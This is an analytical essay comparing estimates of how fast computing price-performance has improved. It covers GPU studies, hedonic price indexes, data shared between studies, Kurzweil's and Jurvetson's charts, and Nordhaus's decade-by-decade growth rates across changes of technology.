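Two studies found different growth rates for GPU speed but similar rates for price-performance. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that FP32 speed doubled every 1.67 years among Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, much faster than in Epoch AI's broader sample. In both studies, speed per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years. Part of the difference in speed growth comes from tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, which Nvidia introduced in 2017. Del Sozzo and colleagues used tensor-core speeds wherever they were available, while Epoch AI's FP32 figures mostly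 cover ordinary cores. The close match per dollar may be partly luck, since the studies also cover different years.

Epoch AI built its sample by merging two earlier datasets, removing duplicates and discarding GPUs from before 2006, whose reported speeds it could not verify. It then repeated the analysis for two subsets. Speed per dollar doubled every 2.07 years among the 26 GPUs used to train notable AI models, and every 2.95 years among the 57 GPUs that offered the most speed per dollar in the month of their release.

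The faster trend among AI GPUs is weak evidence that these chips improved faster. The confidence interval for their doubling time runs from 1.54 to 3.13 years, which includes the 2.46 years for all GPUs. Epoch AI also suggests that AI laboratories became more willing to pay for top GPUs. The AI GPUs from the start of the period offered average value for money, while the later ones were among the best available. The trend therefore reflects both hardware progress and a change in what laboratories chose to buy. The 2026 estimate has the same problem because it is designed to measure purchases.

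The slower trend among the best-value GPUs is statistically significant, but it may reflect a few unusual bargains, which have a large influence on such a small group. An exceptionally good deal early on raises the starting point and makes later progress look slower. Epoch AI's best estimate of the doubling time for GPUs in general was about 2.5 years, and it considered anything below two or above three years implausible given its data.

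Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) updated the AI subset. It covers 47 chips commonly used in AI experiments, including Google's TPUs, and has price data for 33. FP32 performance per dollar doubled every 2.1 years for these chips (interval 1.6 to 2.9 years), compared with 2.5 years for general GPUs. This is almost identical to the 2022 result, even though some prices were derived differently. For chips with no clear release price, such as TPUs, Epoch AI worked backwards from the rental price on Google Cloud, assuming a 40% profit margin for Google.

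A third Epoch AI estimate includes more of what buyers pay for. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) gives a rate equivalent to a doubling every 2.6 years for leading data-centre GPUs. Epoch AI used one eighth of the price of a complete Nvidia server with eight GPUs, which includes the surrounding server and the connections between GPUs that a large AI system needs. Epoch AI adjusted for inflation with an index of producer prices in the data industry instead of consumer prices.

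Del Sozzo and colleagues describe work by the economist Martin Baily and colleagues that covers Nvidia and AMD GPUs of all kinds, from laptop to data-centre models, and uses the speeds of their ordinary cores. Baily's group found that speed grew by 23% a year, prices fell by 1% and the cost of a given speed fell by about 24%. These figures add up only if they are logarithmic rates, in which case price-performance doubled every 2.9 years. If the 24% is an ordinary yearly fall, the doubling time is 2.5 years.

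### Number formats

FP32 makes these studies easier to compare, but it is a poor guide to the best chip for AI. In Epoch AI's 2023 data, the AMD Radeon RX 7900 XTX, a consumer graphics card, offered the most FP32 speed per dollar. In a 4-bit format, Nvidia's RTX 4090 offered about ten times as much speed per dollar as the AMD card. The H100 is about 15 times as fast in FP16 with its tensor cores as in ordinary FP32. An FP32 study therefore makes AI chips look like worse value than ordinary GPUs.

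*To Store or To Regenerate?* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a clean test of the effect on growth. The paper examines whether it is cheaper to store AI-generated images or to generate them again when needed. To forecast GPU costs, it fits trends to data-centre GPUs in Epoch AI's hardware dataset. Epoch AI takes performance figures from manufacturers' datasheets and release prices from sources such as news coverage and price archives.

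Zheng and colleagues calculated price-performance twice, using each GPU's speed in FP16 and then in the shortest format its tensor cores support. The price of a given speed fell by about 30% a year in FP16 and 41% a year in the shortest format, so price-performance doubled every 1.9 and 1.3 years, respectively. The chips and prices are the same in both cases, so the entire difference comes from switching to shorter formats, which added about 19% a year to the growth in operations per dollar.

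A 30% yearly fall in price is a faster improvement than the 30% yearly rise in performance per dollar that Rahman reports. If the price of a given speed falls by 30%, a dollar buys 1 / 0.70 = 1.43 times as much speed, a rise of 43%. At that rate, performance per dollar doubles in 1.9 years, compared with 2.6 years at Rahman's rate.

The FP16 result also depends on which chips are included. Zheng and colleagues give a price of $92 per trillion operations per second for Nvidia's V100, released in 2017, and $16 for the B200, released in 2024. Between these two chips, performance per dollar doubled every 2.8 years, much slower than the fitted trend's 1.9 years. The other GPUs in the sample must therefore account for much of the faster estimate. Older GPUs without tensor cores would have this effect, since they raise the price at the start of the trend.

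### Earlier estimates

Estimates from before 2022 vary much more. At the fast end, the research organisation Median Group estimated in 2018 that FP32 speed per dollar doubled every 1.5 years. This figure deserves little weight because Epoch AI found errors in the work, which the Median Group later corrected. Epoch AI also included the group's data on 223 GPUs in its own larger sample and found a doubling time one year longer.

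At the slow end, AI Impacts estimated a doubling time of 3.7 years from data up to early 2017. The group's next study, *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020), covered more formats and prices. In it, Asya Bergal compared release prices with the prices that shops and resellers charged over time. The shop and reseller prices came from 38,138 records for 352 GPUs, mostly on sites such as Amazon and eBay. To exclude brief discounts on a handful of cards, Bergal removed the cheapest 5% of offers in each period, then fitted a line through the cheapest that remained.

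The study measured three kinds of operation: FP32, FP16, and FP16 fused multiply-add, which performs a multiplication and an addition in one step. The last of these is the kind of operation that tensor cores perform. The tenfold times convert to these doubling times in years:

| Operation | Release prices | Shop and reseller prices |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 3.8 | 5.1 |
| FP16 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| FP16 fused multiply-add | 1.2 | 1.4 |

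Bergal rounded the final estimates to tenfold gains every 17, 10 and 5 years, equivalent to doubling times of 5.1, 3.0 and 1.5 years. Epoch AI's list of earlier work puts the doubling times at 4.4, 3.0 and 1.8 years. In both sets of figures, price-performance takes more than twice as long to double for FP32 as for fused FP16, and the number format affects the growth rate far more than the choice of price does.

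The type of price still has some effect on the FP32 trend. GPUs often get cheaper after release, so a discounted older card can be better value than a new one. In early 2011, for example, the best-value card in the AI Impacts data was AMD's Radeon HD 5850, which had launched at $259 but was selling for about $185. Starting from that lower price makes the later improvement look smaller. Cryptocurrency miners pushed up GPU prices in 2017, but this hardly affected the estimate. With data only up to 2016, the FP32 tenfold time was 16 years instead of 17.

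The very slow FP32 trend also comes from following only the cheapest available performance, as Epoch AI did in its best-value subset. In the release-price data, no GPU beat the best FP32 value of 2017 for the rest of the decade. The fast trend in fused FP16 is also atypical. It covers only about five years, during which Nvidia added tensor cores to its GPUs, and Epoch AI considered its nine data points too few for a confident estimate. AI Impacts suspected that FP16 was catching up because designers were giving it more of each chip, leaving less space for other kinds of arithmetic. Growth from this shift slows once designers have reallocated most of the space.

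## How closely do the estimates agree, and how independent are they?

Estimates of the doubling time for computing price-performance range from one and a half to three years, so the longest is twice the shortest. Some of the agreement between studies comes from researchers reusing each other's data. But a few studies that share no data agree closely, so the trend is not an artefact of a single dataset.

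The table brings together the main estimates. The last row comes from Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, the 2026 analysis of chip sales.

| Study | Doubling time (years) | Period | Hardware | Measure of speed | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | 1.5 | 1945–2006 | Computers | Chained index | Estimated cost of use |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 1.7 | 1944–2003 | Computers | MIPS | Purchase price |
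| Sandberg and Bostrom | 2.3 | Up to 2003 | Computers | FLOP/s on LINPACK | Purchase price |
| Muehlhauser and Rieber | 1.6 | 1940–2014 | Computers | MIPS | Purchase price |
| Coyle and Hampton | 1.5 | 2000–2005 | CPUs | SPEC | Hardware websites |
| Coyle and Hampton | 3.4 | 2005–2015 | CPUs | SPEC | Hardware websites |
| Coyle and Hampton | 21 | 2015–2022 | CPUs | SPEC | Hardware websites |
| Steinert and colleagues | 6.3 | 2015–2025 | Cloud machines | SPEC integer programs | AWS hourly rent |
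| AI Impacts, 2020 | 5.1 | 2010s | Best-value GPUs | Peak FP32 | Shops and resellers |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 2.5 | 2006–2021 | All GPUs | Peak FP32 | Purchase price |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 2.95 | 2006–2021 | Best-value GPUs | Peak FP32 | Purchase price |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 2.1 | 2006–2021 | GPUs used for AI | Peak FP32 | Purchase price |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 2.5 | 2007–2025 | Nvidia data-centre GPUs | Peak FP32 | Launch price |
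| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 2.0 | 2007–2025 | Nvidia data-centre GPUs | Peak FP16 | Launch price |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 1.7 | 2023–2025 | AI chips, weighted by spending | Peak operations × bits | Purchase price, or cost to Google and Amazon |

### How loose the agreement is

Small differences in doubling time compound into large differences in total improvement. Over 20 years, a doubling time of 1.5 years gives an improvement of about 10,300-fold, while the 2.95 years for best-value GPUs gives about 110-fold. Even the two results for Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, 2.0 years in FP16 and 2.5 years in FP32, give gains of about 1,000-fold and 260-fold.

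Random error does not explain all of the spread. Converted to doubling times, the 95% confidence intervals are 1.6 to 1.8 years for Sandberg and Bostrom's MIPS trend, 2.0 to 2.8 years for their FLOP/s trend, and 2.2 to 2.7 years for Epoch AI's trend for all GPUs. The GPU interval lies inside the FLOP/s interval, but the MIPS interval doesn't overlap with either. Most studies that count floating-point operations agree more closely with each other than with studies that count instructions.

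The data are less clear on whether shorter number formats make price-performance grow faster. Using FP16 speeds and prices for 91 GPUs, Epoch AI found in 2022 that price-performance doubled about every 2.3 years, only slightly faster than in FP32. But the interval around that estimate ran from 1.7 to 3.6 years, which is too wide to confirm or rule out the difference that Del Sozzo and colleagues found.

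The usual range of 1.5 to 3 years also leaves out some results. CPUs have improved much more slowly since 2015, and AI Impacts found a doubling time of 5.1 years for the cheapest FP32 performance. A range covering every row of the table would run from 1.5 to 21 years.

Most of the computing estimates are still close together compared with rates for technology in general. Koh and Magee found that information technologies, which include data storage and transmission as well as computation, improved by 19% to 37% a year, doubling roughly every two to four years. Energy technologies improved by only 3% to 13% a year, doubling roughly every 5 to 23 years, and varied much more within each category. Researchers would therefore not find a doubling every two or three years for every improving technology.

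### Shared data

Most of the long-run estimates go back to Hans Moravec's data on early computers or to Kenneth Knight's performance ratings from 1966.

AI Impacts found that several of the estimates draw on Moravec's data. Nordhaus took much of the data for the 2001 draft of his study from Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*. Moravec is also the main source for Koh and Magee's computing data, which Muehlhauser and Rieber extended.

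Kurzweil's chart also draws partly on Moravec's work. Muehlhauser and Rieber could not find the sources for a 2012 version of the chart. But *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm*, the source list for the version in Kurzweil's 2005 book, includes *Mind Children* and a later list of processors by Moravec, along with museum websites, computer chronologies and *PC Magazine*. Sandberg and Bostrom calculated that Kurzweil's 1999 data show a tenfold gain every 6.7 years, or a doubling every 2.0 years. This result differs from Nordhaus's but is not fully independent of it.

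Studies that share data can also disagree. Koh and Magee fitted a constant growth rate to each of six measures of progress. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) reanalysed the same data in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, keeping only the machines that beat every earlier one and allowing the growth rate to change over time. They rejected a constant rate for all six measures and concluded that doubling times were shrinking. They also excluded an incorrect entry for a server from 2001, after Magee confirmed the mistake. Any study that used the original table without checking it would include the same error.

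Sandberg and Bostrom used John McCallum's list of computers, which AI Impacts thought did not draw directly on Moravec. But the list relies heavily on Knight for early machines. McCallum's *CPU Price Performance 1944-2003* credits Knight for 46 of the 50 machines from before 1964, sometimes together with the trade magazine *Datamation*. The speeds are also Knight's. For example, the list gives ENIAC, an electronic computer from 1945, a speed of 0.0000182 MIPS, which is Knight's rating of 0.0182 thousand operations per second in different units.

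The published version of Nordhaus's study uses the same data as Sandberg and Bostrom. He took early performance figures from US Army surveys and Knight, and later ones, up to 2003, from McCallum. His doubling time of 1.5 years and Sandberg and Bostrom's of 1.7 years are therefore based on many of the same machines.

Many of the early figures are estimates. The Shape of Code's *Relative performance of computers from the 1950s 60s 70s* (2023) explains that Knight's ratings come from weighting the times that different instructions take. A systematic error in these ratings would affect Nordhaus's result and Sandberg and Bostrom's in the same direction. A 1980 list by Edward Lias, which McCallum used for some later machines, also relies on weighted instruction times. Some of the prices are estimates as well. For ten machines from 1951 to 1962, including the UNIVAC I, the purchase price in McCallum's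 list is exactly 36 times the monthly rent.

In its *Nordhaus hardware price performance dataset*, AI Impacts warns that the figures from Nordhaus's 2001 draft seem to differ from other sources by orders of magnitude. AI Impacts suspected a mislabelled axis in the draft's chart, but the discrepancy remains unexplained. If every year is wrong by the same factor, the growth rate is unaffected.

GPU studies share data too. Epoch AI's 2022 dataset combines the Median Group's GPU data with data on 413 GPUs that Sun and colleagues compiled in 2019, and its estimates for best-value GPUs and for GPUs used in AI come from subsets of it. Zheng and colleagues also used Epoch AI's data, so their FP16 doubling time of 1.9 years is not independent confirmation. Del Sozzo and colleagues compiled their own dataset, though it probably includes some of the same Nvidia GPUs.

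Lists of earlier work can count the same estimate twice, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. AI Impacts adopted Sandberg and Bostrom's FLOP/s trend as its own long-run estimate. Epoch AI later compared its GPU result with a historical CPU trend from AI Impacts and also listed Sandberg and Bostrom's trend, but these are the same estimate, a tenfold gain every 7.7 years. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that the price-performance of AI chips doubled about every two years from 2006 to 2021, but that figure also comes from Epoch AI.

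### Which studies are independent

Two studies provide independent evidence if they share neither machines nor sources of data. Few pairs meet this standard completely:

| Pair of estimates | What they share | Doubling times (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus; Sandberg and Bostrom, MIPS | Knight's ratings and McCallum's list | 1.5; 1.7 |
| Nordhaus's 2001 draft; Muehlhauser and Rieber | Moravec's data | 1.6; 1.6 |
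| Sandberg and Bostrom, MIPS; Muehlhauser and Rieber | Probably many machines, but no known direct source | 1.7; 1.6 |
| Median Group; Epoch AI, 2022 | Many of the same GPUs | 1.5; 2.5 |
| Epoch AI, 2022; Del Sozzo and colleagues, FP32 | Probably some GPUs, but separate datasets | 2.5; 2.5 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, FLOP/s; Epoch AI, 2022 | Nothing | 2.3; 2.5 |
| Muehlhauser and Rieber, 2000–2014; Coyle and Hampton's fastest scores, 2000–2014 | Possibly some price websites | 1.2; 1.9 |
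| Coyle and Hampton, integer programs with many tasks, 2015–2022; Steinert and colleagues | The SPEC family of benchmarks | 5.9; 6.3 |

The best evidence for a common rate is the match between Sandberg and Bostrom's FLOP/s trend and Epoch AI's GPU trend. The samples share no machines, because the computers in McCallum's list date from before 2004 and the GPUs from 2006 or later. The measures of speed also differ, since LINPACK times a running program, while Epoch AI used peak performance. The match may be partly luck, because the FLOP/s trend is uncertain by several months in either direction.

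Coyle and Hampton's result is also very close to that of Steinert and colleagues, who used rental prices instead of purchase prices. But both studies found that CPU price-performance now takes about six years to double, far outside the usual range. Independent researchers can evidently get similar answers when they measure the same kind of hardware over the same years. That makes the measurements more credible, but it doesn't mean that all computing hardware improves at the same rate.

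An independent source is also of little use if its data are poor. AI Impacts examined a Wikipedia table that apparently shared no sources with the other long-run series. The table implied that price-performance doubled every 1.2 years, but it had only two entries from before 1990. AI Impacts could not verify the 2015 entry, which was less than a tenth of the lowest price it could find.

### Hedonic indexes and official statistics

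The largest disagreement is between direct measures of price-performance and official statistics on computer prices. Statistical agencies often use a hedonic price index, which corrects for quality by estimating what buyers pay for each feature of a product. Economists collect the prices and features of many models sold in different years and fit an equation such as

ln(price) = a(t) + b × ln(speed) + c × ln(memory) + …

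The coefficients b and c measure how strongly price rises with speed and memory. The remaining term, a(t), represents the price level in year t for a computer with fixed features. The hedonic index tracks a(t) over time.

If speed is the only feature in the equation, then

change in index = change in ln(price) − b × change in ln(speed)

If b is 1, a computer twice as fast sells for twice as much, and the hedonic index falls exactly as fast as price-performance rises. If b is 0.5, doubling the speed adds only about 41% to the price, and at steady prices the index falls half as fast as price-performance rises. If b is above 1, the index falls faster than price-performance rises. A hedonic index and a direct measure can therefore give very different results even with perfect data.

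Nordhaus compared his own results with other indexes. The yearly falls below are logarithmic rates after inflation:

| Index | Period | Yearly fall in price | Years to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Economic Analysis, computers and peripherals | 1990–2004 | 17.8% | 3.9 |
| Bureau of Economic Analysis, computers and peripherals | 1969–2004 | 18.7% | 3.7 |
| Bureau of Economic Analysis, personal computers | 1990–2004 | 28.6% | 2.4 |
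| Bureau of Labor Statistics, workstations and computers | 1993–2004 | 31.2% | 2.2 |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics, semiconductors | 1990–2004 | 50.5% | 1.4 |
| Chwelos, desktop computers | 1990–1998 | 37.2% | 1.9 |
| Berndt and Rappaport, personal computers | 1989–1999 | 38.3% | 1.8 |
| Nordhaus | 1969–2005 | 50.7% | 1.4 |
| Nordhaus | 1990–2002 | 57.5% | 1.2 |

For the official computer index since 1969, Nordhaus gives 23% a year in his text and 18.7% in his table, both less than half of his own figure. A fall of 17.8% a year makes computing about six times cheaper in a decade, while a fall of 57.5% makes it more than 300 times cheaper.

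The choice of price index affects measures of the whole economy. In government figures that the National Academies reprinted, US private investment in computers and peripherals rose only from $64.6 billion in 1995 to $74.4 billion in 2002. Because the official price index fell by a factor of five, the estimated quantity of equipment rose almost sixfold. With Nordhaus's rate of price decline, the estimated quantity would have risen more than 50-fold.

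Nordhaus gave two reasons for the gap. The first is that the official indexes did not measure performance directly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' equation for desktop computers, which it used until 2003, included clock speed, memory, hard-drive size and extras such as speakers and a DVD drive, but no benchmark results. If a new processor did more work at the same clock speed, the equation could miss the improvement. More generally, the method works only if the prices of features reflect what they contribute to a computer's usefulness.

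The second reason, which Nordhaus considered more important, is that computers increasingly do much more than compute. His $809 Dell had a $218 processor. If the price of a given processor speed halves in a year and the other parts cost the same, an equivalent computer costs $700, about 13% less. But someone who still spends $809 gets a processor twice as fast, so the cost per unit of speed falls by half.

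The other indexes in the table support this second reason. The official semiconductor index fell almost as fast as Nordhaus's own index between 1969 and 2005, so official methods did not always show slow progress. Chwelos's index of desktop computers included performance and still fell by only 37% a year. It priced a bundle of features that users considered important, including memory, network connectivity and the operating system. Nordhaus's measure is more relevant than an index of whole computers to the question of how much computation a dollar buys.

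From the mid-2000s, the US producer price index showed microprocessor prices falling much more slowly than before, although new chips continued to improve. The economists David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel argued that the index had become misleading. It tracked the price of each chip model for as long as the model stayed on sale. This works when manufacturers cut the prices of old chips as better ones appear, but Intel, the dominant manufacturer, had largely stopped doing so. The index therefore missed much of what buyers gained by switching to a new model, and they proposed a hedonic index instead.

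Pilz and colleagues report that the price of Intel's processors fell 42% a year from 2004 to 2013 and that performance rose 29% a year, and they treat these as two separate gains. But the 42% must already include the improvement in performance. If prices had fallen that fast before any adjustment for quality, a typical $300 processor would have cost about $2 after nine years.

Even so, a 42% fall corresponds to a doubling of price-performance every 1.3 years, much faster than the 2.8 to 4.8 years that Coyle and Hampton found for 2005 to 2015. One possible explanation is that buyers paid a large premium for the fastest chips. If the average price of new processors was steady and speed was the only feature that mattered, b in the hedonic formula would have to be about 2.1. A processor twice as fast would then sell for more than four times as much, which is plausible only with such a premium.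 With steady prices and no such premium, the 29% yearly rise in performance gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, close to Coyle and Hampton's fastest result. The official index may well have understated progress, but the hedonic figure is not necessarily a good estimate of how much more computation a dollar bought.

### What could cause the agreement

Several things could make different studies arrive at similar growth rates, and more than one of them may be at work.

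Shared data can explain only some of the agreement between estimates. When researchers collect new data, their estimates sometimes diverge. For example, Muehlhauser and Rieber's figures for 2000 to 2014 imply much faster progress than Coyle and Hampton's. But shared data cannot explain why Sandberg and Bostrom's growth rate for computers matches Epoch AI's for GPUs.

Shared factories are another possible explanation. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes chips for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, so an improvement in its manufacturing can reach several designers at about the same time. If this sets the rate of progress, different chips from the same factories should improve at similar rates. But AMD's server CPUs, which TSMC made for most of the period Steinert and colleagues studied, improved several times more slowly than Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have since 2007.

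The theory also predicts that chips from separate factories can improve at different rates. Huawei's AI chips could provide a test, since Epoch AI reports that they come from a separate manufacturing chain and made up about 6% of the total in 2025. But Epoch AI's price-performance data include only two Huawei models, too few for a reliable trend. Modern factories also can't explain progress before the integrated circuit was invented.

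The estimates could also agree because buyers abandon products that offer poor value, which forces sellers to cut prices, improve their products or leave the market. Poor-value products also drop out of price lists, so researchers may never include them. If so, price-performance should be similar among products that buyers can easily substitute for each other, and differ widely where they can't.

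Recent chip sales fit this prediction. In Epoch AI's data, quarterly spending on Nvidia's H100 and H200 fell from $23 billion in the third quarter of 2024 to $0.6 billion at the end of 2025, as customers switched to Blackwell chips. Customers still spent $4.4 billion on the H20 in the first quarter of 2025, even though the GB200 was more than five times better value. They did so because export controls kept buyers in China from choosing the GB200. Customer choice can keep rival products close in value, but it doesn't explain why they all improve at a particular rate.

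The remaining possibility is a common economic process, such as competing firms reinvesting their gains. If firms face similar incentives, this process should produce similar growth even in machines with different technologies, factories and customers. The similar growth of early computers and modern GPUs fits this prediction. But energy companies also compete and reinvest, and Koh and Magee found much slower progress in energy. So the process would need something else, such as unusually large room for improvement, to produce computing's growth rates.

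Shared factories, customer choice and a common economic process would all produce similar growth rates among chips sold in the same years, so another study of recent GPUs would not show which matters most. Older machines provide a better test, because vacuum-tube computers were not made in silicon factories and did not compete with modern chips for buyers.

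## Did the trend survive changes of underlying technology?

Price-performance has grown rapidly through every change of technology since the mid-1940s, but not at a constant rate. It grew about as fast after transistors replaced vacuum tubes as before, but the growth rate then varied more than threefold while computers used integrated circuits. Price-performance barely grew before electronic computers.

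### From gears to graphics processors

Mechanical calculators added numbers by turning wheels. Blaise Pascal built the oldest surviving one in 1642, but Nordhaus estimates that inventors had made fewer than 100 working machines by 1800. Calculators became an industry only in the late nineteenth century, when firms such as Burroughs began selling models with keyboards. An operator still had to enter every number by hand, which limited the machines' speed. In a comparison that Burroughs published in 1909, a clerk took nine minutes to add up figures by hand and a minute and a half with the company's machine.

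Electromechanical machines used electricity to drive or control moving parts. Herman Hollerith's tabulator, which the US government used for the 1890 census, read about one punched card every two seconds. It could count the people in each category, but it couldn't subtract, multiply or divide.

A relay is a switch that an electromagnet opens and closes. Engineers could wire relays together to carry out logical steps automatically, but each relay had a metal contact that took thousandths of a second to move. Vacuum tubes have no moving parts and use an electric field to control a current through a near-vacuum, so they can switch thousands of times faster than relays. However, tubes were bulky, gave off a lot of heat and eventually burned out.

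Transistors do the same job in solid semiconductor. Computers first used them as separate parts and later as parts of integrated circuits. In 1971 Intel released the first commercial microprocessor, a CPU on a single chip.

These technologies overlapped. In Nordhaus's data, relay machines date from 1939 to 1944, vacuum-tube machines from 1942 to 1961, transistor machines from 1956 to 1979 and microprocessors from 1971 onwards.

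The later shifts to multi-core CPUs, GPUs and application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs, chips designed for one type of work) changed the arrangement of silicon transistors but did not replace them. The move to GPUs can therefore show whether growth survives a change of design, but not whether it survives a new kind of switch.

### Kurzweil's chart

Kurzweil bases his claim of one accelerating trend on a chart of 49 machines, which runs from electromechanical calculators through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. He says Moore's law describes only the last of these five technologies. On the chart, price-performance doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

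He also fitted a formula to the twentieth-century data:

log₁₀(calculations per second per $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900) / 100) − 11

The logarithm rises by slightly more each year because the first term on the right grows exponentially. Kurzweil calls this double-exponential growth. The formula's doubling time shrinks from 4.1 years in 1900 to 2.2 years in 1950 and 1.2 years in 2000. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he attributed the acceleration to exponential growth in the resources that people devote to computing.

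The formula has predicted poorly since 2000. For 2023 it gives about 11,000 trillion calculations per second per $1,000. In Epoch AI's sales data, the average AI chip sold in early 2023 delivered about 70 trillion 8-bit operations per second per $1,000. Converting to 2000 dollars, which are probably close to the ones Kurzweil used, raises this to about 120 trillion, but the formula's figure is still about 90 times higher. Using the best-value consumer GPUs would narrow the gap but not close it. The comparison also favors the formula, because the chip figures are peak speeds in a very short number format.

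The choice of machines is another weakness. Kurzweil calls them "famous" but gives no other rule for choosing them. Several of the early ones are hard to compare with a computer that someone could buy. Hollerith's tabulator could only count, and the wartime codebreaker had no market price. A later version of the chart includes an Analytical Engine, dated to about 1898. Charles Babbage designed this machine in the 1830s, but nobody has completed one, so its speed and price are guesses. These early machines matter because points at the start of a series have a large influence on its slope.

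The venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson has extended the chart. He later updated steve.blog's *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009) with data up to 2016. The seven newest points in that version are all Nvidia chips, after 30 years in which CPUs dominated. steve.blog's *Moore's Law over 125 Years* (2023) adds Nvidia's A100 and H100 and Tesla's Dojo, an ASIC for AI.

Jurvetson plots only the machines with the best price-performance of their day. He notes that thousands of others lie below the line, including everything Intel had made in the previous 13 years. This is a reasonable way to measure how much computing a dollar could buy from the best available machine. But a chart of record holders can only go up, and a slowdown in one kind of processor doesn't appear on it once another kind has overtaken it. The chart can't show whether the technologies improved at the same rate.

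The unit of computing also changed. Kurzweil's chart measures instructions per second, but the 2016 point that Jurvetson described as "perfectly on the line" was an Nvidia graphics card rated at 11 trillion floating-point operations per second for $1,200. He describes the H100 as a chip optimised for 8-bit AI calculations, which it performs about 30 times as fast as ordinary FP32 ones. On a chart where price-performance doubles every year, using the 8-bit figure instead of the FP32 one adds the equivalent of about five years of progress.

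Jurvetson's figures imply at least two different growth rates. The chart covers a 10¹⁹-fold improvement in about 125 years, an average doubling time of 2.0 years. He also writes that price-performance has doubled every year for the past 35 years. If both are right, it doubled every 3.2 years over the preceding 90 years.

### Successive S-curves

Kurzweil explains the long trend as a series of S-curves. Each technology improves slowly at first, then rapidly, then levels off as it approaches its limits. Before progress stops, another technology takes over and begins its own S-curve, so computing as a whole keeps growing exponentially. Jurvetson gives the same explanation on steve.blog.

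This could produce exponential growth, but it doesn't guarantee a constant rate. Suppose each technology ends up 1,000 times as good per dollar as the one before, which is about ten doublings. If a new technology takes over every 20 years, price-performance doubles every two years in the long run. If one takes over every 30 years, it doubles every three. The growth rate stays constant only if the number of doublings from each technology stays in proportion to the time between takeovers, which the S-curve model doesn't require.

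The model also predicts that growth will slow near the end of each technology's life and pick up after its successor arrives. This pattern is easy to find after the fact, because old and new technologies overlap for years and new ones start slowly. If growth slows, the old technology may be reaching its limits or the new one may still be immature. A fair test needs growth rates for fixed periods chosen without reference to the S-curves.

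In 2001, Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and thought three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, were the obvious successor. Price-performance kept growing, but not because that technology arrived. Nanotubes have not replaced silicon, and the GPUs that took over from CPUs on Jurvetson's chart are made in the same kind of factory.

### Growth rates by period

Nordhaus provides a better test because his dataset isn't limited to famous or record-breaking machines. He fitted a continuous line to the logarithm of the inflation-adjusted cost of computation for 235 devices, allowing its slope to change in 1945 and every ten years after that. Each coefficient measures how much the slope changed, so adding up the coefficients through a given period gives the growth rate in that period.

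The table converts his logarithmic rates into doubling times.

| Period | Main technology | Yearly fall in cost (logarithmic) | Doubling time of price-performance (years) | Gain in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | Manual, mechanical, electromechanical, relay | 0.6% | 116 | 1.1-fold |
| 1945–1955 | Vacuum tubes | 45.1% | 1.5 | 91-fold |
| 1955–1965 | Transistors replacing tubes | 42.5% | 1.6 | 70-fold |
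| 1965–1975 | Transistors and early integrated circuits | 36.3% | 1.9 | 38-fold |
| 1975–1985 | Integrated circuits | 21.6% | 3.2 | 9-fold |
| 1985–1995 | Integrated circuits | 74.3% | 0.9 | 1,700-fold |
| 1995–2006 | Integrated circuits | 60.8% | 1.1 | 440-fold |

The growth rate fell by only 2.6 percentage points when transistors replaced vacuum tubes, which is the best evidence that a growth rate can survive a change of technology. But the standard error of that change is 10.8 points, so growth could plausibly have slowed by as much as 24 points or sped up by 19. Nordhaus got a similar answer with a second method, which compared the typical machine of each decade with that of the next. It gave growth of 38.9% a year from the 1940s to the 1950s and 42.7% from the 1950s to the 1960s.

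Vacuum tubes were still improving very quickly when buyers switched to transistors, and these figures show no sign that they were running out of room for improvement. Kurzweil's model, in which a new technology takes over as the old one reaches its limits, doesn't describe this change well.

The largest swings in growth after World War II came within the era of integrated circuits. Price-performance grew more than three times as fast from 1985 to 1995 as in the decade before, an acceleration far too large to be due to chance. Nordhaus left the cause and timing of the earlier slow period as open questions. His second method puts its start in the 1960s instead of the 1970s.

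The arrival of cheap home computers may explain some of the swing. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested it as a cause of the slowdown in their data. The typical computer in Nordhaus's data had about half as much fast memory in the 1980s as in the 1970s, and only about twice the computing power. If early personal computers offered poor value and later ones caught up, growth would look too slow in the first decade and too fast in the second. Averaging the two decades gives growth of 48% a year, close to the rate for vacuum tubes.

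But other 20-year periods give very different averages. Growth averaged 29% a year from 1965 to 1985 and about 68% from 1985 to 2005, with doubling times of 2.4 and 1.0 years. The choice of periods can therefore make the growth rate look constant or make it appear to more than double.

Steady acceleration fits the data no better. In Nordhaus's series, growth slowed in each of the three decades after 1955, whereas Kurzweil's formula implies that it sped up throughout. Growth was faster at the end of the century than in the middle, but the rate changed irregularly in between.

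Nordhaus points out that the design of computers stayed largely the same during the three decades of gains before his study. Computers stored their programs in memory, following an architecture that John von Neumann had described in the 1940s, and their processors descended from Intel's first microprocessor. The fastest growth on record therefore happened without a new underlying technology, though replacing one technology with another may sometimes be necessary to keep growth going.

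### The break in 1944

The change during the Second World War was much larger. Nordhaus dated it using a Chow test, which checks whether two lines with different slopes fit the data much better than one. The best date for the break was 1944, although neighbouring years fit almost as well.

In Nordhaus's data, the most important change in the trend happened during World War II. This conflicts with Jurvetson's reading of the chart, in which the world wars made no meaningful difference to the trend.

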